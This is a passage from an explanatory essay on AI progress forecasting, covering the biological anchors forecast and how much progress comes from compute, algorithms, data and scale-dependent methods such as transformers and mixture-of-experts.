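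Actual compute grew about 3.6 times a year. Multiplying this by the gain from algorithms gives growth in effective compute of about 10.7 times a year. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6, but that figure is doubtful, because it is also his figure for actual compute, and Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as twelve orders of magnitude, which allows a rough check. Covering it would take 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 30 years at 2.5, and 30 years from 2020 is Cotra's median of 2050. Cotra's rates changed over time, so this isn't proof, but 2.5 looks closer to what was expected. At 10.7 times a year, the same distance takes less than twelve years.

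Underestimating algorithmic progress was the forecast's largest error. It accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall by Alexander's numbers, but only about half by Crox's.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model, rerun with Epoch AI's numbers, gives a date of 2030, but Crox's post shows that reaching this date took a second change. The measured growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the compute required by a factor of about five thousand, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He judged that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and extrapolated from there, and he calls this the more debatable of his two changes. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could estimate the compute required.

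Cotra's date hasn't been tested, because transformative AI as she defined it hasn't arrived. Alexander compares her median with current expectations, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A weak method can also produce a date that looks good. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s using the cruder method of matching the brain's operations per second.

### What each side can claim

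Much of the record supports the view that compute sets the pace. In 2020 a careful forecaster could predict spending and chip prices roughly correctly, and could expect AI to improve as effective compute grew. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data are still the leading method. Alexander concludes that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has occurred, and that AI's improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". His own figures don't support the second conclusion, because actual compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, which means algorithms supplied 46% of the growth in effective compute.

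Yudkowsky can claim that the largest error in the forecast's inputs concerned knowledge, as he had warned, and that his reasoning pointed towards earlier dates. Alexander grants him the second point. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning produced results quickly or because somebody found something better. So far, deep learning has been producing results quickly.

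*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, though it admits that they don't quite feel like a paradigm shift. Earlier GPT models each used about a hundred times as much training compute as their predecessor. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet AI progress sped up. On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

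One commenter replied that the extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, and that reinforcement learning produced quick gains partly because developers had started from almost nothing. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to count as a new paradigm. It does seem much smaller than the change from balloons to aeroplanes, since reasoning models are the same kind of neural network with further training. But it sped up progress, which a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed.

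The essay also criticises the anchors. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander replies that this hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave the more plausible ones in the middle. The essay compares this to trusting an economist whose forecast averages the return of Christ with the arrival of helpful aliens. Averaging reduces error when guesses scatter around the truth, and nobody had shown that the anchors did.

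In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a defender of the report said that forecasting from compute was a bad method but better than any other that people had tried. The defender thought its main flaw was leaving out the help AI would give to AI research. Davidson's model included that help, but by Alexander's account this moved the median only from 2053 to 2043, so most of the remaining gap must have another cause.

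The surprise about algorithms doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's view of progress either. In his debate with Hanson, he expected a few deep insights to make the difference, while Hanson expected many improvements to accumulate steadily. If efficiency has tripled every year as regularly as Alexander describes, that looks more like what Hanson expected.

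## How much progress comes from compute, algorithms and data

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that upset Cotra's forecast is one of several estimates, which range from about 1.6 times a year to about 60 times. Compute has supplied most of AI's recent progress if the lowest estimate is right, and about a quarter of it if the highest is right.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers compare two training methods by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an old method reaches a test score with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and a new one reaches it with 10^23, the gain is three. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this gain over time.

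Effective compute is training compute times this gain, so counting the factors of ten in each divides the credit:

compute's share = log(growth in compute) / (log(growth in compute) + log(compute-equivalent gain))

Hernandez and Brown (2020) reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that, from 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and training became 25 times as efficient. Together, these gains increased effective compute about 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for about 80% of the increase, or 5.5 of 6.9 factors of ten.

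The formula has no separate term for data. Training on more text takes more compute, so the growth in compute already includes the growth in the amount of text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at 2.5 times a year. If the text is better, a model can reach the same score with less training, so most studies count better text as algorithmic progress, even if the algorithms haven't changed.

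### Estimates from published models

Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency directly by retraining later image networks from public code and counting the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half the compute per pass.

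The 44-fold figure depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown still thought 44 was probably too low, because the measurement starts with AlexNet and leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over the methods of 2011. They guessed that DQN, an early game-playing program, could have needed a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well if it were simply scaled up, but nobody will run that experiment. This leaves a gap for anyone testing the insight-limited view, since savings are hardest to measure for ideas that make something possible for the first time.

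For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated progress statistically instead of retraining models. They collected scores on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They then fitted these scores with a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and token becomes more effective by a fixed percentage every year. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. The first version of the paper gave an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version widened it to 2 to 22 months, or a gain of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

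The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation of the central rate from 2014 to 2023. The data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. The paper puts the growth in compute over the same years at a million-fold in its text but 17 million-fold, or about seven orders of magnitude, in its chart. Its conclusion that compute supplied slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute fits the chart. If compute had grown a million-fold, the share would be 58%.

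Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages the improvement each one brings. They attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to larger models and more training text, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Scaling accounts for about 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and about 93% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. These shares are higher than the two-thirds figure partly because they divide up the fall in perplexity, whereas that figure divides up factors of ten in effective compute. Estimates of 60% and 90% may therefore describe the same models.

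The study also estimated the gains from two well-known ideas. The transformer was equivalent to about 7 times the compute (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 46), or nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate. The correction that produced Chinchilla was equivalent to 2 to 4 times the compute for the largest models of the day, or 8 to 16 months of progress.

The most serious criticism is of the assumption that the quality of algorithms depends only on the year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this makes every laboratory equally good in any given year, which is plainly false. In an online exchange titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, the participants puzzled over a chart on which DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher did better than two groups of open models from 2023.

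Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, which can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If those laboratories are already ahead and see no need for more data, the fit overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the pattern.

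Whitfill leaned towards thinking that Ho and colleagues had overestimated algorithmic progress, based on one piece of evidence. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, loss falls with the amount of text according to an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If text helps as much as the experiments show, the fit attributes gains from scaling to algorithms, and its growth rate for algorithmic progress is about nine times too high. Taken literally, this would reduce the estimate from a near-tripling every year to a yearly gain of about 12%. Whitfill called the argument a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

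Old tests of loss are also a poor guide to current models, which people judge by what they can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability. To separate compute from everything else, they needed to know how much ability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They had enough data for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series. The average of the three gave an algorithmic gain of 6 times a year. Individually, the families gave 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range was 1 to 50. When extra compute seems to help less, the calculation attributes more of the progress to algorithms. This effect is exponential, so modest differences between families produce very large differences in the estimate.

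### Catching up, and holding the data fixed

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and picked a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and used a line through those models to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that weighted the levels by how much he trusted them was nearly 60-fold.

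The rate varies widely between scores. The compute requirement fell by 30,000 times a year at a score of 45, but by about 2 times a year at a score of 50, an estimate based on two models. One critic argued that large, inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 had produced the high figures, because almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The critic withdrew that claim after Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model and got 44 instead of 60, with the median still at 16. Other objections remain, including that later models have had more training aimed at benchmarks and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Scher expected the requirement to fall by 20 times in the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

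Even if the figure of 16 is right, it describes companies that are catching up. They know the goal is reachable, can often read how others got there, and can train on text that the leader's model generates. The leader has none of these advantages, so a catch-up rate shouldn't be used to calculate what drives progress in the best models.

The lowest estimate comes from a contest. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on a fixed set of text as fast as possible on eight chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach of MIT analyses the records and finds that the compute required has fallen about 30-fold since GPT-2, or by a factor of about 1.6 a year. That is far above the 12% a year that Whitfill's argument would imply. The evidence is some of the cleanest available because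 the contest publishes every winning program. But the models are very small, and some of the tricks probably don't work on larger ones, while others may suit only this contest.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of the two statistical studies, reviewed the field for Epoch AI. His best guess was that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all of training, not only pre-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He warned that he might give a different figure on another day. He found it most persuasive that several imperfect methods all point to a gain of several times a year. As a simple example, he noted that the open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, which works out to a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

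He was uneasy about his own estimate, though. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

### What compute's share comes to

If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate in Alexander's review of the biological anchors forecast, then compute's share of progress depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress goes into the formula.

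| Estimate | What counts as algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Compute's share | Share across the stated range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach (2026) | Better training of a small model on fixed text | 1.6 times | 73% | No range given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Better pre-training, including better text | 3 times | 54% | 24% to 77% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Higher benchmark scores for the same compute | 6 times | 42% | 25% to 100% |
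| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | All improvements in training | 10 times | 36% | 25% to 65% |

The growth of compute is also uncertain. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) expected it to slow from 4.5 times a year to about 3.5, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5. At 5 times a year, compute's share of progress would be 77%, 59% and 41% for yearly algorithmic gains of 1.6, 3 and 10 times. Using the higher growth rate changes each share by about five percentage points, while the choice of algorithmic estimate changes it by nearly forty.

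The estimates in the table cover different things and different years, so averaging them would be a mistake. Gundlach excludes better data and everything after pre-training, while Anson Ho's guess includes both, so 1.6 and 10 could both be correct. The 2024 study ends before the first reasoning models appeared, and a real acceleration since then would make later estimates higher.

Some figures may also count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he is no expert on training language models, suspects that this figure includes gains already counted as growth in compute. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and finds that it can use only 40% of the larger cluster's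 capacity. When its engineers get back to 60%, they make training 1.5 times as efficient. Anyone who has already counted all the new chips as growth in compute, and now counts this improvement as algorithmic progress, is counting it twice. The same problem could affect any estimate that comes from inside a company.

Even an exact split between compute and algorithms would not settle what caused the progress, because their effects multiply and each makes the other more useful. A better algorithm gives a company a reason to buy more chips, and more chips let it find and use better algorithms. Ho and colleagues suggest that their sevenfold figure may understate the transformer's contribution because the transformer also gave developers a good way to use far more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain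 comes from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute, so part of the algorithms' share may depend on compute.

### Better data

Differences in training data may explain Anson Ho's puzzle about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho credits the best version of this argument to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train on web pages almost as they found them, but now they filter and rewrite the text and add large amounts of material that other models wrote for the tasks they care about. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which sells data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

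Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but doesn't measure how much it improves a model. Patel and Han measured this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and text collections representing the years 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, and the text from a copy of GPT-2's web pages to a heavily filtered collection called UltraFineWeb. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text improved scores as much as 12 times the compute would, and the newest recipe as much as 3.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two thirds of the gain.

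The two results are not fully consistent. If the gains from the newest recipe and the newest text were independent, as Patel and Han think they mostly are, together they should equal about a 44-fold increase in compute. The joint gain they report, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 times over six years. Either the improvements overlap or the scores are too noisy to give reliable multiples, so "two thirds" is best read as "more than half, in small models, on these tests".

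How much a dataset appears to help depends heavily on the tests used. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored much lower than those trained on GPT-2's web pages, probably because the benchmarks ask multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han also expect filtering to help large models less, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything, and a developer who filters too hard soon has to repeat the same text. They add that many improvements in training recipes saved little compute but stopped large training runs from failing, a benefit that tests on small models can't show.

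Gundlach had examined the same question and was less convinced. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense with fewer than 30 billion tokens of modern educational text, against roughly 100 billion for the original, and matched the smallest GPT-2 with fewer than 10 billion. Better data may explain only part of this 3- to 10-fold gain, because OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages about ten times, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout. Gundlach guesses that higher quality, with the amount of text held fixed, gave a 2- to 4-fold gain, and that much of the rest came from knowing how much text to use, which is an algorithmic improvement by any reasonable definition.

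Byrnes takes a position between the two. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the transformer itself, amount to less than a factor of 10 in total. As a check, he looked at Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering for particular chips 2.5, and better data 8. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, and did not measure them. On his figures, data is the largest single factor, at about a third of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

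Part of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better data contributed at most a factor of 3 from 2012 to 2023, which seems to rule out Millidge's view, but they judged models by loss on ordinary text. A commenter argued in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* that the benefits of good data are especially likely to show up in performance on tasks. For example, a model trained on thousands of worked mathematics problems will do better on a mathematics test but may be no better at predicting a random web page. Both sides can therefore be right, though performance on tasks matters more to the question of what makes AI more useful.

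As a rough illustration, if we use the middle estimate of 3 times a year and divide the algorithmic part in the proportions found with Patel and Han's small models, compute supplies 54% of the growth in effective compute, better data about 30%, and better algorithms in the strict sense about 16%. The shares for data and algorithms could easily be reversed with larger models or other tests.

### Distillation

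Developers also get better data from models they already have. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. By the usual accounting, this is a compute-equivalent gain of about 30.

The accounting leaves out the compute that went into BERT. The distilled model learned by imitating BERT, so it depends on a model that had already been trained with more compute. Distillation therefore makes algorithms look better than they are, most of all in studies of catching up. It also explains how the cost of a given ability can fall very quickly without the leading models improving any faster. Byrnes thinks it is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality has been falling about threefold a year.

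Distillation can't explain all of the gain, however. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify from their 2025 calculation and still found a sixfold gain per year.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for a large algorithmic advance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match one. It fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models at different amounts of pre-training compute, then used the curve to compare GPT-4o with o1, which was probably GPT-4o with reasoning training added. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Estimates across several tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of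 about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

Compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 22 months. One change in training matched that increase, which made it worth almost two years of ordinary scaling. This is clearer evidence than any of the yearly averages that insight limits progress.

But about half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from letting the model think for longer. If the total gain was tenfold, training accounts for roughly threefold, and the remaining threefold comes from compute used for every answer instead of during training. This estimate is based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is its predecessor plus reasoning training, which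 Anthropic has not explicitly said.

The gain varied widely by subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and guessing where a photograph was taken hardly improved. Mathematics improved most, probably because its answers are easy to check. Benchmarks contain many questions with easily checked answers, so a tenfold gain on them may correspond to a smaller gain in ordinary work.

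Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the recent speed-up in the best models' scores to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Something other than reasoning models, perhaps better data, may have started the speed-up, or the date may be wrong. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on made-up data with no speed-up, the test gave a false positive 38% of the time.

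### Where human-made data belongs

The old dispute was between hardware and insight, and data written or chosen by people doesn't fit neatly on either side. Data written by models is close to compute, because a developer can have a large model write a billion practice problems, and a company with more chips can produce more of them. Filtering data is closer to insight, though the insights are modest. One successful method trains a small program to predict which pages will improve a model, and developers find out whether such a method works mainly by trying it. A long series of useful adjustments like these fits Hanson's picture of innovation better than Yudkowsky's.

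Another kind of data comes from doctors, lawyers and mathematicians, who are paid to set problems and explain, step by step, how they would solve them. This is very close to what Hanson meant by content. He had expected people to type it in, which looked like his worst mistake when GPT-3 learned so much from ordinary web pages. He now looks less wrong because experts are typing it in, although they write examples for a general learning method rather than logical statements like those Lenat's team wrote for Cyc.

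Sutton's essay fits this case awkwardly, because the method that learns from these examples is still general, but expert time doesn't get cheaper when chips do. If progress on practical work comes to depend on expert time, its pace will depend partly on how fast companies can find experts and record what they know. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) treats this as one of the more serious objections to very rapid progress, and concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

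Counting expert-made data as content also weakens a common argument for the insight-limited view, that ideas account for all the growth compute doesn't explain. On the rough division above, compute leaves 46% of the growth unexplained, and strictly algorithmic improvements account for only about a third of that.

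## Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute

Progress divides cleanly between compute and algorithms only if a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Some algorithms seem to help more as compute grows, and in that case the share of progress credited to each depends on which is counted first.

Suppose a new training method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 at a developer's current compute budget, and by 40 at a budget 100 times larger. A developer who adopts the method and increases its budget a hundredfold ends up with 4,000 times the effective compute. Compute's share of that gain depends on which change is counted first. If compute is counted first, it contributes a factor of 100 and the method contributes a factor of 40. If the method is counted first, it contributes a factor of 10 and compute contributes a factor of 400. On a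 logarithmic scale, compute's share is 56% in the first case and 72% in the second.

### How an advantage can grow

A scale-dependent algorithm is a method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. Two scaling laws with different exponents are enough to produce one. Suppose the loss above the irreducible floor follows a power law in compute C for both methods:

old method: A × C^−a

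new method: B × C^−b, with b larger than a

The gain f is the number for which the new method, using only C/f, matches the old method using C. Setting the two losses equal and solving for f gives:

f = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is constant and the two methods are parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. If the new method's line is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows. When a/b is 0.7, the gain grows as C^0.3, and since 10^0.3 is about 2, every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain.

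In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives an example of how this can mislead people. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the older design was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a study using the older design as its baseline would report an extra factor of ten in algorithmic progress over those years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

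### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They replaced newer components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

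| Newer choice | What the component does | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalising before each step, not after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network where each token stands | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation | Supplies the non-linear step in each layer | 1.17 times |
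| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how fast the adjustments shrink | Under 1.05 times |

The combined gain from several changes was also smaller than the product of their separate gains. When the team reversed four of the changes at once to make a "retro" transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a difference of 3.55 times, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33. From the older LSTM design to a modern transformer, multiplication predicted 21.7 times and the fitted curves showed 7.9. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 times for the retro transformer and 5.9 times for the LSTM.

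Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold gain at this scale, even after adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test. Either most of the 22,000-fold gain was an error, or it appears only in larger models.

### LSTMs against transformers

They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text, then fitted a power law to each family, assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore steepened the slope a lot, and the later refinements hardly changed it. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 nats to 29-fold at 4.4 nats.

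With these exponents, a/b is 0.72, so the advantage grows about 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in the old method's compute, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the new method's. Over six orders of magnitude, the advantage grows 48-fold by the first measure and 210-fold by the second, so anyone quoting a growth rate should state which method's compute it is based on.

The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla correction. It doesn't fit the formula above because it changed how developers divide compute between model size and training data, rather than the network's design. The split given by OpenAI's earlier rule was further from the best one at larger budgets. Under the team's formula, the gain from correcting this is about 1.2 times for a run of 10^20 FLOP and about 7 times at 10^23.

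They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in factors of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, trained by OpenAI's earlier rule | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes assumed to help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

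So two changes account for 88% of the gain. The total is about 2.1 times a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' figure of almost 3, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

The 88% is the share of algorithmic progress that came from two changes whose advantage grows with compute. Part of that advantage was already there at small scale, so growing compute produced less than 88% of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the decade's algorithmic progress was about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, that is 37% of the 3,360-fold total, so about 63% of the gain needed more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using larger figures from an earlier version of the study. The gain was 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but would have been 155-fold, or about half as much on a logarithmic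 scale, if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

### Progress relative to what?

If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, its measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Each model gets more training compute than the last, and nothing else changes. The series improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but by 0% a year compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

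Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much worse off developers would be if they had kept using LSTMs, and the second measures whether they are still finding better methods. A forecaster who uses the first rate in place of the second will expect a stream of new methods that may not exist.

The statistical studies are vulnerable to this problem because they assume that algorithms improve steadily over time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho largely accepts this criticism of his own work. He writes that much of the measured gain could have come from scaling up a handful of innovations, with few new ones along the way.

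### How far to trust the extrapolation

Ho also rightly calls the extrapolation heroic. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The models were also barely usable. A loss of 5.3 nats means that a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%.

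The result is very sensitive to the two exponents, which differ by only 0.026. When the team made that gap 25% wider or narrower while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder test, which also changed the predicted losses within the measured range, gave totals from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case. The total has also changed as the team revised its work. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, about twice the current figure, though the share from scale-dependent changes was again close to 90%.

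That share is steadier than the total, but it depends on what the team counted. They left better data and better tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens) out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain. Adding their upper estimates, 3 times for data and 1.68 times for tokenisers, would reduce the share from 88% to about 74%. They also ran no experiments on data or post-training, and post-training has produced many of the gains since 2024.

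The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar work on the LSTM might improve its curve. They followed a respected 2017 training recipe and tuned the learning rate for each design. But under that recipe, training could trace an LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer learned from passages of 128. Short passages may have hurt the transformer too, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that its advantage was in later tokens.

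Imperfect tuning can make an optimiser's advantage seem to change with scale when it doesn't. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers and found that the advantage of the best ones over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew from 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reported a steady advantage of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers adjusted the settings properly for each model size. With a slightly worse adjustment rule, the advantage of one optimiser, Muon, fell below 1.1 times at the largest size. Imperfect tuning could also make a constant advantage seem to grow.

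### Evidence from other experiments

None of the studies that discuss the result repeats the LSTM comparison at a much larger scale, though Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier speech experiment in which transformers also had the steeper curve. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes closest to replicating the finding that changes to the transformer since GPT-2 have saved little compute. Patel and Han measured a 3.7-fold gain from newer training recipes at 10^19 FLOP, which supports that finding. Their runs were far larger, but they did not test LSTMs.

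The strongest evidence on LSTMs complicates the claim that transformers' advantage over them grows with compute. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) uses 672 training runs, reaching 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, to compare transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that doesn't use attention. With about 22 tokens per parameter, total loss fell at nearly the same rate for both, with an exponent of 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for transformers. (These exponents include the irreducible loss, so they aren't comparable with Gundlach's.) xLSTM also had the lower loss at every budget tested. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of a passage's length, while xLSTM's compute grows only in proportion to length, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM model.

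Some of the team work for NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, and other groups need to confirm the result. If it holds, attention isn't the only way to get a steep scaling curve, and the transformer was one of several good designs. Its invention would then look a little less like a unique insight. But xLSTM appeared seven years after the transformer and borrows some of its structure, so it doesn't show that someone else would have found an equally good design by 2017.

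In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of the network's many sub-networks, or experts, so the model can have many parameters while using few of them at a time. Based on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues credited this design with a twofold gain in compute efficiency that stays constant with scale. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and found that the gain rises with compute. They predicted a gain of over 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and checked it by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model, which used all 6.1 billion of its parameters for each token and took about seven times as much compute to train.

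Their formula implies that the advantage of such a design grows by about a quarter for each tenfold rise in compute, much more slowly than the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, apparent progress against dense transformers would be about 15% a year instead of zero. Forethought concludes that the original study understates scale dependence. That seems right for current models, although Gundlach and colleagues point out that the better ways of scaling the number of experts mostly came after 2023, when their study ends.

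The optimiser ADANA may be a new example. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compares it with two other strong optimisers. ADANA starts behind both but improves faster as training runs get longer, eventually catching up with one and becoming competitive with the other. The other two optimisers' advantage over AdamW is mostly 1.3 to 1.7 times, so the gains at stake are modest so far.

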